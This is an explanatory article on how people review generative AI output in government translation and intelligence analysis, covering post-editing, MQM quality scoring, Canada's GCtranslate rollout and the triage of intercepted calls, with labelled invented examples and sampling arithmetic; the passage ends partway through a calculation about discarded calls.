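# Human review of generative AI outputs in government translation and intelligence analysis

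## What human review is and where it enters government work

In human review of generative AI, a person examines an AI output before or after it is used and can correct, reject or escalate it. Generative AI is software, usually built on a large language model, that produces new text, speech or images in response to a request. Government agencies use it to translate documents, sort foreign-language material, summarise case files and draft intelligence assessments. Canada gave its whole federal public service an AI translation tool in June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

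Agencies that describe using generative AI for translation or intelligence analysis usually add that a person checks the result. This can mean that a linguist compares every sentence with the original, or that an official reads an English summary once before forwarding it. How useful the check is depends on what the reviewer has available, when the check happens, and what the reviewer is allowed to do about a problem.

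### Why the errors are hard to see

A language model generates text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the request, the source document and the text so far, and picks among the likely ones. Training on enormous amounts of human writing makes the output grammatical, natural in tone and, most of the time, correct. But nothing in this process guarantees that a sentence matches the source document, and inaccurate sentences usually read as smoothly as accurate ones. Developers can add searches, citations or a second pass in which the model checks its own draft. These steps can remove errors, but those that remain still look like correct text.

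In an invented example, police in an English-speaking country take a written statement from a Spanish-speaking witness about two people, Marcos and Ana. It includes the lines "Creo que eran las diez. No vi a Marcos salir del almacén. Su hermano le dio las llaves." A machine translates them as "It was ten o'clock. I saw Marcos leave the warehouse. His brother gave him the keys." The witness wrote that she thought it was ten and that she did not see Marcos leave. The third sentence is a guess, because "su" can mean "his" or "her" and "le" can mean "him" or "her", so the brother could be Marcos's or Ana's, and either of them could have received the keys. A current system would probably translate three sentences this short correctly, but one such error in a forty-page file is enough to mislead a reader, who could not detect it from the English alone.

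The annotation rules in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) require annotators to mark an omission only on the source text, because the translation contains no words to mark. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, omission or truncation was the most common major error. The major errors also included reversed negations. Grok 4.3 had 48 major omissions or truncations, while GPT-5.5 had nine major errors in total. These counts come from passages where the translations had drifted furthest, so they don't give an error rate for ordinary text or for a police statement.

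A reader's ability to notice translation errors depends heavily on whether they know the source language. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Participants saw short Spanish messages with English translations, judged each translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" (I stepped on letters and signs in many languages) became "Write letters and signs of many languages". Visitors with strong Spanish detected every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes of meaning, and those with none noticed neither. Both of these weaker groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, yet the type of error made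 no significant difference to participants' confidence. The experiment was a low-stakes game with errors planted by the experimenters, and a trained caseworker would presumably read more carefully, but careful reading of the English alone would not recover a "not" that the translation had left out.

A reviewer who knows both languages can still miss errors when rushed. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional translators mark errors in English-to-Russian translations. The translators took a median of 6.31 minutes per segment, roughly a paragraph, and found an average of 4.66 errors in each. Annotators in the standard industry evaluation had taken 34 seconds and found 0.65. The two groups also differed in qualifications and marking scheme, so the gap cannot be attributed to time alone. A third group, less qualified than the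 professionals but using essentially the standard scheme, took about two and a half minutes and found 3.34.

Two machine systems from 2024 scored slightly better than the human reference translation on the same experts' weighted error counts. Human translators also make errors, and a fair test of review has to account for that.

### Two chains of work

An official translation is drafted from the source text, revised, and then released. When a machine writes the draft, the revision step becomes post-editing, which means correcting the machine translation against the original text to a stated standard of quality. ISO's *Translation services — Post-editing of machine translation output — Requirements* (2017) is the international standard for full post-editing, the most thorough version, which ATC, a British association of translation companies, describes as reaching a quality comparable to human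 translation. Translators also recognise a lighter version, and ATC says the coming revision of the standard keeps the distinction. The US government's *Introduction to translation technology* advises agencies to have a competent human translator check all translations, though the page is old and based on executive orders from 2000 and 2023.

Much foreign-language material never gets a full translation. An agency may make only a gist, a short, rough rendering that lets someone decide whether the material deserves one. The wording of a gist can be clumsy, but it must not omit an important line, because then nobody orders the full translation and no later reviewer can catch the error.

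The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists six steps in producing an intelligence assessment: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Collection yields raw intelligence, which nobody has yet examined thoroughly. In processing, staff decode messages, translate broadcasts and put reports from human sources into usable form. Analysts then weigh material from several sources and combine it into finished intelligence, an assessment written for decision-makers. In *What is Intelligence?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, lists the president, military commanders and Congress among the readers of finished intelligence. In practice, a reader's question can restart collection, and evaluation goes on throughout.

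The two chains meet at processing. Suppose the witness's three sentences came from an intercepted letter and the analyst reads no Spanish. The analyst receives "I saw Marcos leave the warehouse" and bases an assessment on it. A senior colleague can check the draft against tradecraft standards, the written rules on sourcing, uncertainty, alternatives and argument, and find nothing wrong, because the reasoning is sound even though it relies on a false translated sentence. AI output may also enter at several steps of one assessment. In the speech that Defense One covered, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis described tools that would sort material, flag trends, help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards.

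### Four points at which a person can intervene

Before the AI runs, someone chooses the material. In the police case, an officer decides whether the statement is suitable for machine translation and makes sure that every page goes in. This step takes little effort and is easy to overlook. Choosing material also includes triage, which means sorting it by likely importance so that people examine only part of it. People doing triage at least glance at what they set aside, but when software does it, nobody sees a wrongly discarded letter, and careful review of the remaining letters will not find it.

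A reviewer can check each output against its source before anyone uses it. This is what most people picture when an agency mentions a human check, and it is the only one of the four review points at which a person can stop a particular error before it has any effect. It is also the most expensive, since the cost rises with every document. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts.

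A reviewer can examine a sample of outputs after they have been used. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations planning this to record the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the error rate they will tolerate. A linguist who rechecks fifty of last quarter's statements might find the lost "not" and have the system changed, but a prosecutor may already have charged Marcos by then. An agency can use sampling to measure how well the system performs in general, but it helps an individual only if someone reopens the case.

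Some reviews begin when the person affected appeals or complains. For example, a witness may read the English version of her statement, or have a friend read it to her, and object to it. This requires little work from the agency, but it works only when the affected person sees the output, understands it well enough to spot the fault, and knows where to complain. The subject of an intelligence assessment normally never sees it, so the nearest substitute is a decision-maker who doubts a passage and asks where it came from.

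The right mix of checks depends on how the AI is used. The UK Government (2025), in its AI playbook for departments, wants people to validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. When a chatbot must answer too quickly for anyone to read each reply first, it asks for full testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool, and a way for users to report problems and prompt a human review.

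### What review can change

Wherever it happens, review can alter the outcome in four ways.

- Correct: the reviewer changes the output and it goes forward. The linguist restores "I think" and "did not".
- Reject: the reviewer discards the output and the work is redone another way. If the machine has skipped a page and confused Marcos with Ana throughout, translating afresh is quicker than repair.
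- Escalate: the reviewer passes the problem to someone with more knowledge or authority. No amount of Spanish settles whose brother it was, so the linguist flags the sentence and the officer goes back to the witness.
- Withhold: the output stays out of use, for a time or for good. The witness cannot be reached and the charging decision is due tomorrow, so the agency keeps the translation out of the file.

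Rejecting an output means turning down the draft, while withholding it means stopping its release, and a junior reviewer may have the power to do only one of these. An agency's claim that "a human reviews every output" is much easier to assess once the agency has said which of the four actions its reviewers can take and how often they take each.

The share of drafts that reviewers change can be misleading on its own. If they change 2%, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving drafts without proper scrutiny, a habit that researchers call automation bias. Telling these apart requires an estimate of how many errors the drafts contained and what share of them reviewers caught, known as the catch rate. The ICO asks organisations to log each override with the reason for it, and suggests testing whether reviewers' input is meaningful by giving them deliberately misleading information.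 It also warns that reviewers can introduce errors that the AI had not made. For example, a linguist who "fixes" a correct translation adds to the number of changes but makes the output worse.

Sign-off is separate from review. It is the formal act by which a named person takes responsibility for releasing a document, and it does not show that anyone checked the content. A senior prosecutor who reads no Spanish can properly sign the file containing the witness's statement. The signature establishes who answers for the file but does not correct the missing "not". The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* states that staff should review and validate outputs before using them and, under a separate heading, that people remain responsible for decisions. In a small office, one person may review and sign a document in one sitting, which makes the two easy to confuse. Evidence of review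 consists of tracked edits, queries sent back to the witness, an override log, or a record of the time spent.

### What the public record shows about classified work

The US government publishes an inventory of its agencies' AI uses. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The intelligence agencies and the Pentagon are exempt, and other agencies may leave out their national security uses. Because of the Pentagon's exemption, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, left the Defense Department out of its inventory review when it studied generative AI at 12 agencies.

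Even the civilian figures are hard to interpret. Government Executive reports 105% growth since 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%, which implies a larger starting count. The total also mixes active systems with pilots, plans and retired projects. Some disclosures are also less detailed than before. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its risk management more fully the year before.

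Public information about the intelligence services' use of AI comes mostly from speeches. In an April 2026 speech, Ellis said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called it "fully autonomous". Defense One, which called the speech a "rare public glimpse" of the agency's practice, reported only that AI had generated the report. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), a version of the Defense One article, adds that humans would still be "looped into the process" when the planned AI assistants arrive. These accounts don't establish whether an officer read the first report before it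 went out or could have stopped it, since a person may still have reviewed a report that was "written without humans".

*CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported CIA Director John Ratcliffe's view in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach and had to "move fast". This statement of intent conveys the leadership's appetite for risk but not what a reviewer does with a draft. Audits are more informative. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) described a GAO finding that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That staffing count is solid evidence about capacity, but it does not show how often analysts corrected, rejected, escalated or withheld anything.

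Unclassified research is the remaining substitute, and there is little of it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies on AI in cyber investigations and open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly available material. More than twenty of the studies named invented content as a concern. Only one system built for open-source intelligence had its rate of invented content measured from end to end. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce. The review recommends using AI for collection and triage and leaving verification to analysts, but it also found that verification was among the least studied stages of the work. Outside the agencies, most conclusions about reviewers of classified material are therefore inferences from translators, caseworkers and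 experimental volunteers.

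## Translating official documents: AI drafts and human correction

Government translators corrected machine drafts long before large language models existed. Canada's Translation Bureau, which serves the federal departments, began translating weather alerts automatically around 1977 and gave its translators neural machine translation in 2017. Both dates come from *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), a recorded talk from the Canada School of Public Service. Now an official with no training in translation can also produce a draft in fluent French or English in seconds, and often decides alone whether a translator will see it.

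### From request to release

Suppose a Canadian department has to warn a town about contaminated water. The 400-word notice is in English, and its main sentence is "Residents should not drink tap water before Friday." The department needs a French version by the afternoon.

The first step is to decide how much a mistake would matter. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* asks whether an error could harm someone's reputation, misinform people, lead to complaints or legal action, endanger health or safety, or violate someone's language rights. If the answer to any of these five questions is yes, as it clearly is for the water notice, the Bureau advises asking a professional translator to review the AI translation or to translate the whole text. It is sensible that the questions concern the consequences of an error rather than the difficulty of the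 text, because the sentence about tap water is very easy to translate, yet an error there would do more harm than one anywhere else in the notice.

The software then searches for earlier translations. Translation offices keep lists of approved terms and a translation memory, a database of segments (usually sentences) that they have already translated. If last year's notice contained the same sentence, the software inserts the old translation, called an exact match. If it contained a similar sentence, the software offers that translation for correction, as a fuzzy match. *AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) describes a typical setup at Welocalize, the translation company where Nunziatini and Speroni work, in which 36% of segments came straight from the memory, 19% were fuzzy matches, and machine translation supplied the other 45%. A fuzzy match can be similar in wording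 but different in meaning. For example, "Residents should boil tap water before drinking it" is close to this year's sentence but gives the wrong advice.

The AI then drafts whatever the translation memory could not supply. Some tools send the model one segment at a time, so the model may translate a pronoun such as "it" without seeing the sentence that shows what the pronoun refers to.

A translator now post-edits the draft. In light post-editing, the translator repairs the meaning but leaves clumsy but clear French alone. In full post-editing, the translator also corrects terminology, grammar and tone. If the draft reads "Les résidents devraient boire l'eau du robinet avant vendredi" (residents should drink tap water before Friday), either kind should restore the missing negation, but only full post-editing would also fix a stiff phrase elsewhere.

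For an important text, a second translator compares the French with the English again. An office short of time may have the second person read only the French. That person would probably notice the reversed sentence in the water notice from the context, but a wrong date or street name would look normal.

Finally, an official approves both versions and publishes them, and the translator saves the corrected segments to the translation memory. Any remaining error can reappear next year as an exact match. Welocalize's system deliberately leaves exact matches unchanged because people have already approved them, so it would not correct the error.

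### Scoring a translation

Translation companies and researchers often measure translation quality with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator compares the translation with the source, marks each error, and gives it a type and a severity. In the version that Nunziatini and Speroni used, the types were accuracy, fluency, terminology, style, design (such as broken layout), locale convention (such as date formats) and verity (whether the content suits the place where people will read it). The severities were neutral, minor, major and critical.

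Each severity carries penalty points, and the total is then divided by the length of the text. Organisations can choose their own weights. Suppose the department counts 0 points for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and calculates:

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words)

Draft A of the water notice reads well but loses the negation, which the annotator marks as a critical accuracy error. It gets 25 penalty points over 400 words and scores 93.75. Draft B keeps the negation but has 18 minor style errors, such as repeated words and stiff phrasing. It gets 18 penalty points and scores 95.5. Draft B therefore ranks higher despite its clumsy style, and it would need more than 25 such errors to fall below Draft A.

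The result depends heavily on the severity label. If the annotator calls the lost negation major, Draft A gets only 5 penalty points and scores 98.75, comfortably ahead of Draft B. Length also affects the score. A 4,000-word report whose only error is critical still scores about 99.4, so an office that releases everything above 98 would publish it. A sensible pass rule therefore needs both a minimum score and a ban on critical errors.

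Popov and colleagues' experiment showed that scores also depend on who does the marking, so two offices could report very different scores for identical translations.

### What post-editing saves

Offices adopt AI drafts mainly to save time. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care* (Martikainen, Smolander and colleagues) measured how much time they saved four in-house translators at Western Uusimaa, a Finnish public authority that runs health, social and rescue services in a bilingual region. From March to June 2024, the translators worked on their usual assignments, mostly from Finnish into Swedish, leaving out anything with sensitive or personal data. They translated half the segments of each text from scratch and post-edited drafts of the other half, which OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied through a plug-in for their normal translation software.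 The researchers estimated the time from the software's time stamps.

The comparison covers 908 segments. Translators worked at 2.75 characters per second when post-editing and 2.40 when translating from scratch, so post-editing was about 14% faster. But one translator produced 61% of the segments and was 2% slower with the AI. The other three were 18%, 28% and 102% faster. Weighting the four translators equally raises the average gain to 37%, but it falls to about 15% without the translator who doubled in speed, whose result is based on only 102 segments. The comparison also excludes every segment that took more than 30 seconds per word. This removes breaks, but it may also remove some of the time translators spent looking things up.

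A second dataset, from three of the translators, records their edits to the drafts. They accepted 11% of the Finnish-Swedish segments without edits (141 of 1,261) and 16% of the Finnish-English ones (18 of 112). The researchers measured the amount of editing with the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves that turn the draft into the final text, relative to the text's length. They reversed the scale so that 100 means a perfect match, so the averages of 55 for Swedish and 46 for English correspond to roughly 45 and 54 edits per 100 words.

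This heavy editing does not mean that half the words were wrong, because translators may rewrite to suit their own style, as Martikainen and colleagues point out. Unedited segments may also contain errors that the translator missed. The setup handicapped GPT-4 because it had no list of approved terms, it worked segment by segment, and the translators could neither see nor change its standing instructions. The 11% figure comes from an early trial of a model that is now more than three years old, so it is not a sound estimate for current systems.

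In an experiment closer to legal work, twenty-seven professional translators worked on government legal documents, from English into Spanish. They translated from scratch, post-edited machine drafts and evaluated quality with an adapted MQM scheme, while keylogging software recorded their time and edits. GPT-4's raw translations scored higher overall than those of DeepL and Google Translate. Post-editing took significantly less time than translating from scratch and produced texts of similar overall quality. This is good evidence that an agency can use AI drafts for legal documents without lowering average quality, if professionals correct them. It is weaker evidence about rare, serious errors, because reversing the meaning of one clause in a long contract may barely change the average score.

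The newer results from Nunziatini and Speroni suggest that drafts now need less correction. In Welocalize's system, a language model revises a first translation using style guides and past examples before any person sees it. The company tested the system on 71,262 segments of commercial text translated from English into ten languages. The revised drafts differed from the reference translations by the equivalent of 11 or 12 edits per 100 words, compared with 20 to 22 for Google Translate, DeepL and a language model translating directly.

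The languages, texts and resources all changed, so the difference from the Finnish figures does not measure two years of progress. The reference translations were also human post-edits. If translators made them by correcting the company's own drafts, the comparison would favour those drafts. Still, the human evaluation also favoured the best configuration. Sixty professional translators assessed a sample of 6,618 segments without knowing which system had produced which version. They ranked the best configuration first 57% of the time and DeepL first 38% of the time.

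The gains were uneven across subjects. The best configuration averaged 0.06 major or critical errors per segment in marketing texts, but 0.22 in texts about medical devices, or about one for every four or five segments. The medical sample was small, and Nunziatini and Speroni treat such results as directional. Even so, it would be a mistake for a department to trust the tool with health advisories because it had translated newsletters well.

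### Letting software choose what people read

If translators don't have time to post-edit everything, automatic quality estimation can try to pick out the segments that most need it. A model trained on earlier translations and people's ratings of them uses the source and the new translation to predict how good the translation is, without a human version for comparison. The office sets a threshold and sends every segment that scores below it to a translator.

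In a hypothetical office, 100 of 10,000 translated segments contain a serious error. Software flags 2,000 segments for review, including 80 of the 100 with errors. Translators read only the flagged segments and catch 90% of the errors in them, so they fix 72 and leave 28 uncorrected. Reading 2,000 segments at random would fix only about 18 errors, while reading all 10,000 would fix 90. With the software, translators therefore fix 80% of the errors that full review would fix, while reading a fifth of the segments.

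Of the 28 errors that go out, 20 are in segments that nobody opened, so better translators would not catch them. The office would also find it hard to discover these errors, because they are spread over 8,000 unflagged segments. At one error per 400 segments, a spot check of 200 would find none of them about 60% of the time.

How often real software misses serious errors is therefore the important question, and there is some reason for pessimism in Nunziatini and Speroni's results. They compared two versions of Welocalize's system, one that started from Google Translate and one that also used fuzzy matches from the translation memory. The automatic metrics rated the two as equal or put the second slightly ahead. The human translators found about 60% more major and critical errors in the second. These metrics had a human reference translation to work with, which quality estimation does not.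 (They also measure overall quality and were never meant to find one dangerous sentence, so this is only indirect evidence against a tool built for that purpose.)

The same data suggest a simpler method, which is to send fuzzy matches to a translator. They made up 19% of the segments in the second version but accounted for 33% of its severe errors, so their severe error rate was roughly twice that of the other segments. An office already knows which segments came from fuzzy matches, so it doesn't need to predict anything. Total errors are a poorer guide. Korean had few errors overall but a relatively high concentration of severe ones, and Spanish had the opposite pattern, so a manager who assigned reviewers by total errors would send them to Spanish.

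Quality estimation should not decide whether a translator reads the water notice, which at 400 words is short enough to review in full. It makes more sense for a backlog of thousands of low-risk pages that would otherwise get no review.

### GCtranslate

The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* reported in May 2025 that Canada's Translation Bureau was hurrying to build GCtranslate, the federal government's tool, because public servants were putting potentially sensitive material into free online services while demand for official translation fell. In the CSPS talk, Zepporah Toh, a senior director for AI at the Bureau's parent department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, said that employees had grown impatient with waits of days or weeks.

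The department launched the tool for its own staff on June 10, 2025. In September it extended access to five more organisations, including the federal police and the financial intelligence agency, and the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025) publicly announced the tool as a prototype. Wider deployment started on April 30, 2026, and continues gradually until March 2027. Part of the public service therefore did not yet have the tool in June 2026, although that month's announcement has "government-wide" in its title. By June the tool had translated over 300 million words, according to the Government of Canada.

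Toh acknowledged that the team worked quickly and "did not have the time to actually go through all of those processes", meaning the usual project documents, approval gates and committees. The model was trained on the Bureau's own bilingual texts, and the government says that translators still assess the quality of its results and that it will retrain the model periodically on professionally curated data. These measures check the system in general, but a user's particular email is checked only if somebody reads it.

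Who should review an AI translation depends on the document. The Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* (May 2026) makes GCtranslate the default for routine internal translation. Departments must have a professional translator review "high-impact" translations, such as public-facing texts or texts for ministers. Review is "strongly recommended" for all other translations, but the notice does not specify who should do it.

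*GCtranslate*, a set of training slides from Public Services and Procurement Canada, lists laws, Cabinet submissions, strategic plans, contracts and anything for public release as texts in which errors could have serious consequences. It lists informal emails, Teams messages, personal notes, invitations to internal meetings and the minutes of those meetings as appropriate for AI translation. The second list is mostly reasonable, but minutes are a strange inclusion because people consult them later to find out what a committee decided, and an AI translation can drop the "not" from "did not approve".

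Some documents fall between the two groups. Safety instructions for a department's own warehouse staff are internal, but an error in them could injure someone. Under the Translation Bureau's five questions, they should go to a professional. Under the notice, a manager could call them high-impact or routine, and managers in a hurry will presumably tend to call them routine.

In the routine case, the reviewer is usually the person who pasted in the text. The slides tell users that they "must carefully review" the output, but an English-speaking official translating into French may not be able to judge the result. Review also takes time. When the slides were made, about 800 people a day were using the tool for about a million words, or 1,250 words each. At the Finnish translators' post-editing speed, and allowing six characters per word, a professional would need about 45 minutes to check that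 much. It seems unlikely that many officials spend that long on it every day. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) offered the tool to its whole staff, "regardless of function or location", as help with daily work.

The slides also report user satisfaction above 90%. This is poor evidence of accuracy, because the museum visitors in Xiao and colleagues' experiment were about equally confident regardless of the type of error in a translation. Users can, however, judge whether the tool is quick and convenient.

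*The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (November 3, 2026), from the Canadian technology news site MobileSyrup, summarised the problem as "a ton of translating errors" in the tool's first six months. That period fits the wider roll-out that began in April, not the 2025 pilot. The phrase gives no error rate and does not distinguish a silly word in a Teams message from a wrong instruction on a public web page. Only the web page error would show that a required check had failed, because the rules required a professional translator for public web pages but not for Teams messages.

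The department's own slides contain one specific error, "Bin" translated as "Poubelle", without explanation. "Poubelle" is a correct French word for a rubbish bin, so the original was probably a person's name or something else that should have been left unchanged. A careful reader would catch this error even without much French. It is a memorable training example but a rather reassuring one, because the dangerous errors look like normal text.

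Before the November report, the government said that translators remain essential. In its June announcement, it described them as having a "critical role in ensuring quality", and a departmental representative made a similar point in The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*. In the same article, Nathan Prier, president of the union that represents the translators, said that machine translation loses "critical nuances" and is far from able to handle complex legal or technical texts on its own.

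Vachon (2026) reports in *Fédéral* that the union has since made the more specific complaint that AI translations increasingly go out without review, both in Parliament and across the federal government. Antoine Hersberger, a spokesperson for its translation group, said that the tool has become an excuse for lower quality, because clients often expect hundreds of thousands of words within days. At the Finnish speed, 200,000 words would take one translator about 120 hours, or three working weeks. Finishing within days would require either a large team or a very light check, and a department that chose the light check could still truthfully say that a professional had reviewed the text.

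The union has an obvious interest, since the Bureau plans to shed 339 employees through attrition over five years, as Morrison (2026) reported in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*. Its members are also best placed to see which translations reach them and which do not. Knowing the share of high-impact translations that a professional reviewed would largely settle the matter. Departments must confirm within 90 days of getting the tool that they have implemented the notice, but the notice does not require them to report that share.

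In Western Uusimaa, by contrast, GPT-4's draft appeared inside the translators' own software, and a translator accepted or changed every segment. Officials therefore didn't have to guess whether a text was risky enough to need a professional. But four translators can handle only so much text, even if the AI makes them 14% faster, whereas a Canadian official using GCtranslate has no daily limit.

### When the alternative is no translation

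Defenders of unreviewed AI translation can answer much of this by pointing out that most of these texts would never have reached a translator. Toh says people use the tool for "things that never even went to the Bureau to start with". The fair comparison for its output is therefore an untranslated email that half the team cannot comfortably read, rather than a professional translation.

Toh's figures support this, at least for volume. Toh said that in three months the tool had translated four times what the Bureau typically handles in a year. The yearly figure presumably covers only the Bureau's work for that one department, since the tool's running total was only 142 million words. If so, the Bureau would have translated about a quarter of a year's volume in the same three months. Even if the tool had replaced all of that work, it would make up only about 6% of the tool's output. Word counts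 exaggerate the new demand somewhat, because people may run the same draft through several times as they revise it, but 6% is low enough that these repeats are unlikely to change the conclusion.

But those few percent may include the documents that matter most. People send a text to a translation bureau, and wait days for it, because they think it is important. The Logic reported that official demand had fallen before GCtranslate was introduced, which suggests that at least some work was already moving from translators to machines. The argument does not apply to that work, because the alternative was a professional translation. For text that staff would otherwise have pasted into a free website, GCtranslate is clearly better on confidentiality, whatever its accuracy.

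An unchecked translation can do harm even when the only alternative is no translation. Let B be the benefit of a correct translation, H the harm of a misleading one, and p the chance that the translation misleads. Releasing it unchecked is better than releasing nothing when (1 − p) × B > p × H, or equivalently when p < B ÷ (B + H). For an invitation to a staff lunch, H is no bigger than B, so a translation that misleads people a third of the time would still be worth sending. If a wrong water notice does fifty times as much harm as a right one does good, p must be below about 2%. A current system may well manage that on a short, plain text. But the department could also have a translator check the notice by the afternoon, which is almost certainly better than releasing it unchecked or releasing nothing. During an evacuation, when a two-hour delay could itself cause deaths, publishing first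 and correcting later may be the right choice.

H can be large because readers notice a missing translation more easily than a wrong one. A French speaker who receives an English notice knows she has not understood it, and can ask a neighbour or call the department. If she receives a fluent French notice with the wrong advice, she has no reason to ask anyone.

The argument that an AI translation is better than nothing is weaker for Canada's two official languages, because providing no translation is often unlawful. The notice cites the Official Languages Act as its reason for recommending review, with the aim of equal quality in English and French. The argument is much stronger for languages that a government has no duty to provide. Martikainen and colleagues note that most of Western Uusimaa's projected population growth will come from people whose native language is neither Finnish nor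 Swedish. The authority's four translators work mainly between those two languages, with a little English. A new resident who reads none of the three may have to choose between an AI translation and no translation, and the in-house team may have nobody who can check the AI translation. The authority should at least label the text as unchecked and give a number to call.

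## Sifting and translating foreign-language intelligence

Unlike a department that needs a French water notice, an intelligence agency that intercepts 10,000 phone calls knows very little about most of its material and has to choose which calls a linguist will hear. Linguists used to make that choice, but software now makes much of it, which limits what a later reviewer can catch.

*NSA Linguists Panning for Gold* (2003), an article in SIDToday, an internal newsletter of the National Security Agency (NSA), describes the older arrangement at the agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. Linguists scanned incoming intercepts, alerted the report writers as soon as they found something, and then produced a full text, a translation or a gist. A senior linguist who knew the target's slang and culture checked this work, and the report writers later checked their draft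 with the original linguists. Linguists therefore handled the material from the first scan to the final report.

### One call through the chain

In an invented example, an agency intercepts a short call between two people in Mexico. One says, "Abren hasta las ocho. Llegan con Marcos y traen los cuernos." A linguist who knows Mexican Spanish would understand this as "They don't open until eight. They're coming with Marcos and bringing the AK-47s." In Spain, the first sentence would mean that a place stays open until eight. "Cuernos" literally means "horns", but it is also short for "cuernos de chivo" ("goat's horns"), Mexican slang for the AK-47.

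Software first identifies the language, because this determines which speech model processes the call and which linguist might receive it. The label "Spanish" is correct here but doesn't specify the dialect. A wrong label produces a nonsense transcript and can send the call to someone who doesn't speak the language. This error is more likely when the line is noisy or the speakers switch languages. For a seized document, the equivalent step is turning a scan into text, and bad handwriting causes similar problems.

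The software then transcribes the call. "Marcos" sounds exactly like "marcos", the Spanish word for frames, so the software may transcribe the name as the noun. If the translation then reads "frames", a later search of the English translations for "Marcos" will not find the call. Transcription software can also add words. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its speech model, can make up text that no one said, including violent rhetoric, according to an Associated Press investigation from February 2025. Invented threats are especially harmful in this work because analysts search for threats.

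Unclear speech makes this work harder. In July 2025 the Jerusalem Post reported that Israeli intelligence had difficulty with the speech of the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, partly because they often chew qat, a mild drug, while they talk. A linguist who reads only the transcript sees a clean sentence and may not know that the speaker was mumbling.

The machine translation comes next, "They are open until eight. They arrive with frames and bring the horns", followed by a one-line gist, "Caller discusses opening hours and a delivery." All three mistakes make the call sound like ordinary shop business. A current model would probably translate the slang correctly, and might get the opening time right if told that the callers were Mexican.

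Better translation does not solve the problem of code words. One person familiar with Israel's systems told the Washington Post in December 2024 that Hamas operatives often used "batikh", the Arabic for watermelon, to mean a bomb. Since "watermelon" is the correct translation, a linguist would need to know the callers well enough to recognize that talk of fruit was unusual for them before suspecting another meaning.

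In GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, Mark Segal, as director of research at the NSA, described one method for the next stage, search and triage. Trained people label some documents as important or unimportant, and a model learns from those labels to sort a much larger collection. Such a model ranks material higher when it resembles what people have already found important. The call about frames and horns resembles thousands of dull calls, so the model is likely to rank it low.

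Newer tools can search by meaning. They turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers in any language. An English question can then find a Spanish sentence that no one has translated. Primer, which makes analysis software for US intelligence agencies, promoted this approach in the Washington Times (2024), though a vendor's description is weak evidence of how well it works. Searching the Spanish directly avoids errors in the English translation, but it doesn't correct errors in the Spanish transcript, such as "marcos" instead of "Marcos".

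If the call passes triage, a linguist opens it and sees the translation, the transcript and details such as the time and the phone numbers. The recording may be harder to reach. In the Israeli system that the Associated Press described, listening to the original audio and viewing a translated transcript each took an extra step. Listening would expose a sentence that the software had invented, but the linguist would have to know who the callers' associates are to tell whether the caller meant Marcos or frames, which sound the same.

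Finally, someone reports the finding, for example that Marcos will arrive with rifles after eight. Readers need to know whether a linguist listened to the recording, read only the transcript, or did neither. This information can easily be lost. A former senior Israeli military official told the Washington Post that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from analysts or AI. Another doubted that the person preparing the report always knew.

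### What triage discards

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 calls matter. Triage software passes 1,000 calls to the linguists, including 90 that matter. This is a good result, since the software has found 90% of the important calls and cut the linguists' work by 90%. The linguists recognise all 90.

The other ten important calls are among the 9,000 that triage discarded. More careful reviewers would not find them, just as they would not find errors in the unflagged segments in the hypothetical translation office. But readers of the translations might have noticed those errors, whereas a discarded call reaches no one.

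The agency could have linguists check a random 500 of the 9,000 discarded calls. Each important call has a 5.6% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of the ten is:

(1 − 500 ÷ 9,000)^10 ≈ 0.56

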